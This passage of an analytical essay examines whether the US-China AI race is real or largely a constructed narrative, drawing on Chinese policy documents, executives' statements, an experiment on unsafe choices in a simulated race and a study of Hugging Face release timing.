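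Leads can last in some technologies. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where a few producers have stayed ahead for decades because of their factories and their engineers' unwritten know-how. A lead in chips might therefore last even though a lead in models does not. They accept this, and think a country that wants to stay ahead should invest in chip design, data centres and power.

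They also warn that belief in a race can create one. Each country invests to protect itself, the other takes the investment as a threat and invests more, and each round looks like proof that the race was real all along. They worry most about safety, since they expect labs in a race to test less, either because they are under more pressure or because the race gives them an excuse.

The usual reply is that competition with China is real, whatever anyone calls it. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Chinese companies have come within months of the best American models and compete with American companies for the same customers. Prasad and Welch also think the race has no finish line, but conclude that relative position therefore always matters. Arbel and Tokson themselves say that an American lead is worth having.

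This reply shows that the two countries compete, but not that the winner takes everything, and only a prize that large would justify skipping a month of testing. Countries also compete in medicines and cars, and still regulate both. The reply does weaken the claim that talk of a race is to blame. If companies and governments have strong reasons to compete, they would probably hurry even if politicians stopped calling it a race.

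### Who built the story, and what China wants

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, calls the idea of a race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he wrote with three colleagues, argues that American companies, investors and policy groups did the most to spread the idea.

The article shows that many of them had something to gain. At a 2018 Senate hearing prompted by a privacy scandal at his own company, Zuckerberg warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an influential essay in 2024 that called for a trillion-dollar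 effort to beat China. Soon afterwards he started an investment fund that buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies.

Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental work. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the United States start a "Manhattan Project-like program" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

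The warning could be true even when the person giving it had a financial motive, and some of those who gave it were not selling anything. The story also had some basis in China's actions, since it took off after China published its 2017 plan. Dario Amodei warned that same year that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", Triolo recalls, and later became a leading advocate of winning it. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the policy groups the article describes as influential.

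Chinese government documents give some support to Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries use at once, rather than to a weapon. The government has also not pooled the country's chips, as a national project to build AGI would require. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

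Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than their government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence in which AGI is only a stage. These statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that the race exists mainly in American imaginations. Judging by its spending, though, Alibaba is far from leading such a race. It plans to spend about $18 billion a year, while the four American companies planned to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026.

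The roadmap therefore shows that one of China's largest companies wants superintelligence, but not that the Chinese state is trying to get there first. Anyone planning an American slowdown would be wrong to assume that China has no interest in superintelligence, but would also have little public evidence for assuming a Chinese crash programme.

It is also unclear whether China's caution comes from choice or necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that Chinese labs have too few chips and too little money to bet everything on ever larger models. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think that AI must first learn to act in the physical world. If chips became plentiful, those scientists might keep to their view, but a government that had been cautious only because it lacked chips might speed up.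 Published plans also would not reveal a secret programme, such as the one the Soviet Union ran to develop germ weapons.

The best direct evidence that American talk of a race affects China is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when Washington published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant told one meeting that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One remark cannot show how much Chinese policy changed, but it describes how race talk could make premise 1 more true, by weakening the people in the rival country who favour restraint.

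### A race between paid volunteers

Experiments can test whether people take more risks when a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each pair to play two companies competing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know which round would be the last.

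The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability was

risk of a setback = risk ceiling × share of rounds played unsafe.

The ceiling was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a ceiling of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

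The rules make it possible to work out a player's average winnings in a race of nine rounds, assuming that tied players share the prize whether or not one of them has a setback:

| What happens | Ceiling of 10% | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players are always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| The player makes one unsafe move and the rival makes none | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both players are always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
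| The player is always safe and the rival is always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A single unsafe move puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize if the rival stays safe. The risk of that move is small even under the highest ceiling, because it makes up only a ninth of the rounds. At the two higher ceilings, both players would do much better if they both stayed safe than if they were both unsafe throughout. But each is tempted to make one unsafe move, and the other then has to answer it or lose.

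Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the ceiling was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected a separate test of each player's willingness to take risks to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10% group later.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. People were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. For a player who had just played safe and was level with the rival, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 65%. The pattern appeared in every version of the analysis that included the rival's last move.

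The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe play, is less certain. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely significant when the analysis accounted for each player's opening move (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

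These patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment, because researchers who search their data after their predictions fail can find patterns that arose by chance. The patterns also do not show cause and effect, since each move depended on everything that had happened before. The players were not AI executives, and 44% came from South Africa. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe caused by one AI lab could hurt every lab.

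The experiment cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices, let alone that talk of a race does, because every pair competed under the same rules and got the same description of the game. The paper's advice to reduce competitive pressure goes further than its data. To test the effect of such talk, researchers would have to give two groups the same game and tell only one of them that it was a race their side had to win.

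The most interesting finding for a unilateral slowdown is that players were more likely to make a safe move after a rival's safe move than after an unsafe one. Many players in this game therefore responded to restraint, contrary to Premise 1, which is that a rival would carry on regardless. However, a player who relied on that response and stayed safe could still lose the entire prize to a single unsafe move.

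### What has made AI companies hurry

Companies have sped up in response to rivals, but those rivals were often American. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three years later Altman declared one at OpenAI, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on many tests. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising.

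OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, less than two weeks after that announcement. Nobody can develop a frontier model from scratch in that time, so at most the alarm helped OpenAI finish and release it sooner. The company also sped up one product by delaying others. Moving staff this way can change what customers see within days while adding little to the overall pace of research.

The clearest reactions to a Chinese model came after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Altman promised to bring releases forward, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it, according to Arbel and Tokson. Meta was trying to learn from a follower, whereas diffusion is usually described as running from the United States to China.

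In each case a company reacted to a competitor's product rather than to a speech about national rivalry. Executives have cited the Chinese threat mainly when asking governments for money, chips or lighter rules. They may also believe in the threat and work faster because of it, but the known episodes do not show this.

If American labs hurry mostly because they compete with one another, a law that slowed them all would remove much of the pressure. Chinese models would still add some, but perhaps less than the reaction to R1 suggests, since R1 alarmed people partly because it was so cheap and unexpected.

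### Haste among smaller developers

Thousands of small developers adapt open-weight models and publish the results on Hugging Face, where other users can "like" them. Earlier releases get more likes. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) studied 66,935 adapted models built on 805 popular base models from 2024. It compared the number of likes each adapted model received with how many days after its base model it appeared, and with how many others based on the same model came out that week.

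Models released later received fewer likes, even after Liu and colleagues accounted for how often users had downloaded the model and its base. They estimate that a month's delay is associated with about 3% fewer likes, and a year's delay with about a third fewer. Doubling the number of competing releases in the same week is associated with about 4-5% fewer likes. A developer that spent another week on testing would therefore lose only a small share of its likes.

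Even this small penalty may be an overestimate. Liu and colleagues counted likes on a single day in February 2026, so models published soon after their base model had up to a year longer to collect likes than those published at the end of the period. Counting downloads only partly corrects for this.

The study also cannot show that anyone rushed. The days between two releases do not show how long a developer worked on the second, and likes measure popularity rather than quality or safety. Hill and Stein's 2025 study of structural biology, which Liu and colleagues used as their model, provides better evidence that competition lowers quality. Hill and Stein could check quality directly because biologists have objective measures of how accurately a team has worked out a protein's shape. The most promising proteins attracted the most teams, who finished faster and did poorer work. Those teams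 were competing to publish first, without any talk of a race between nations.
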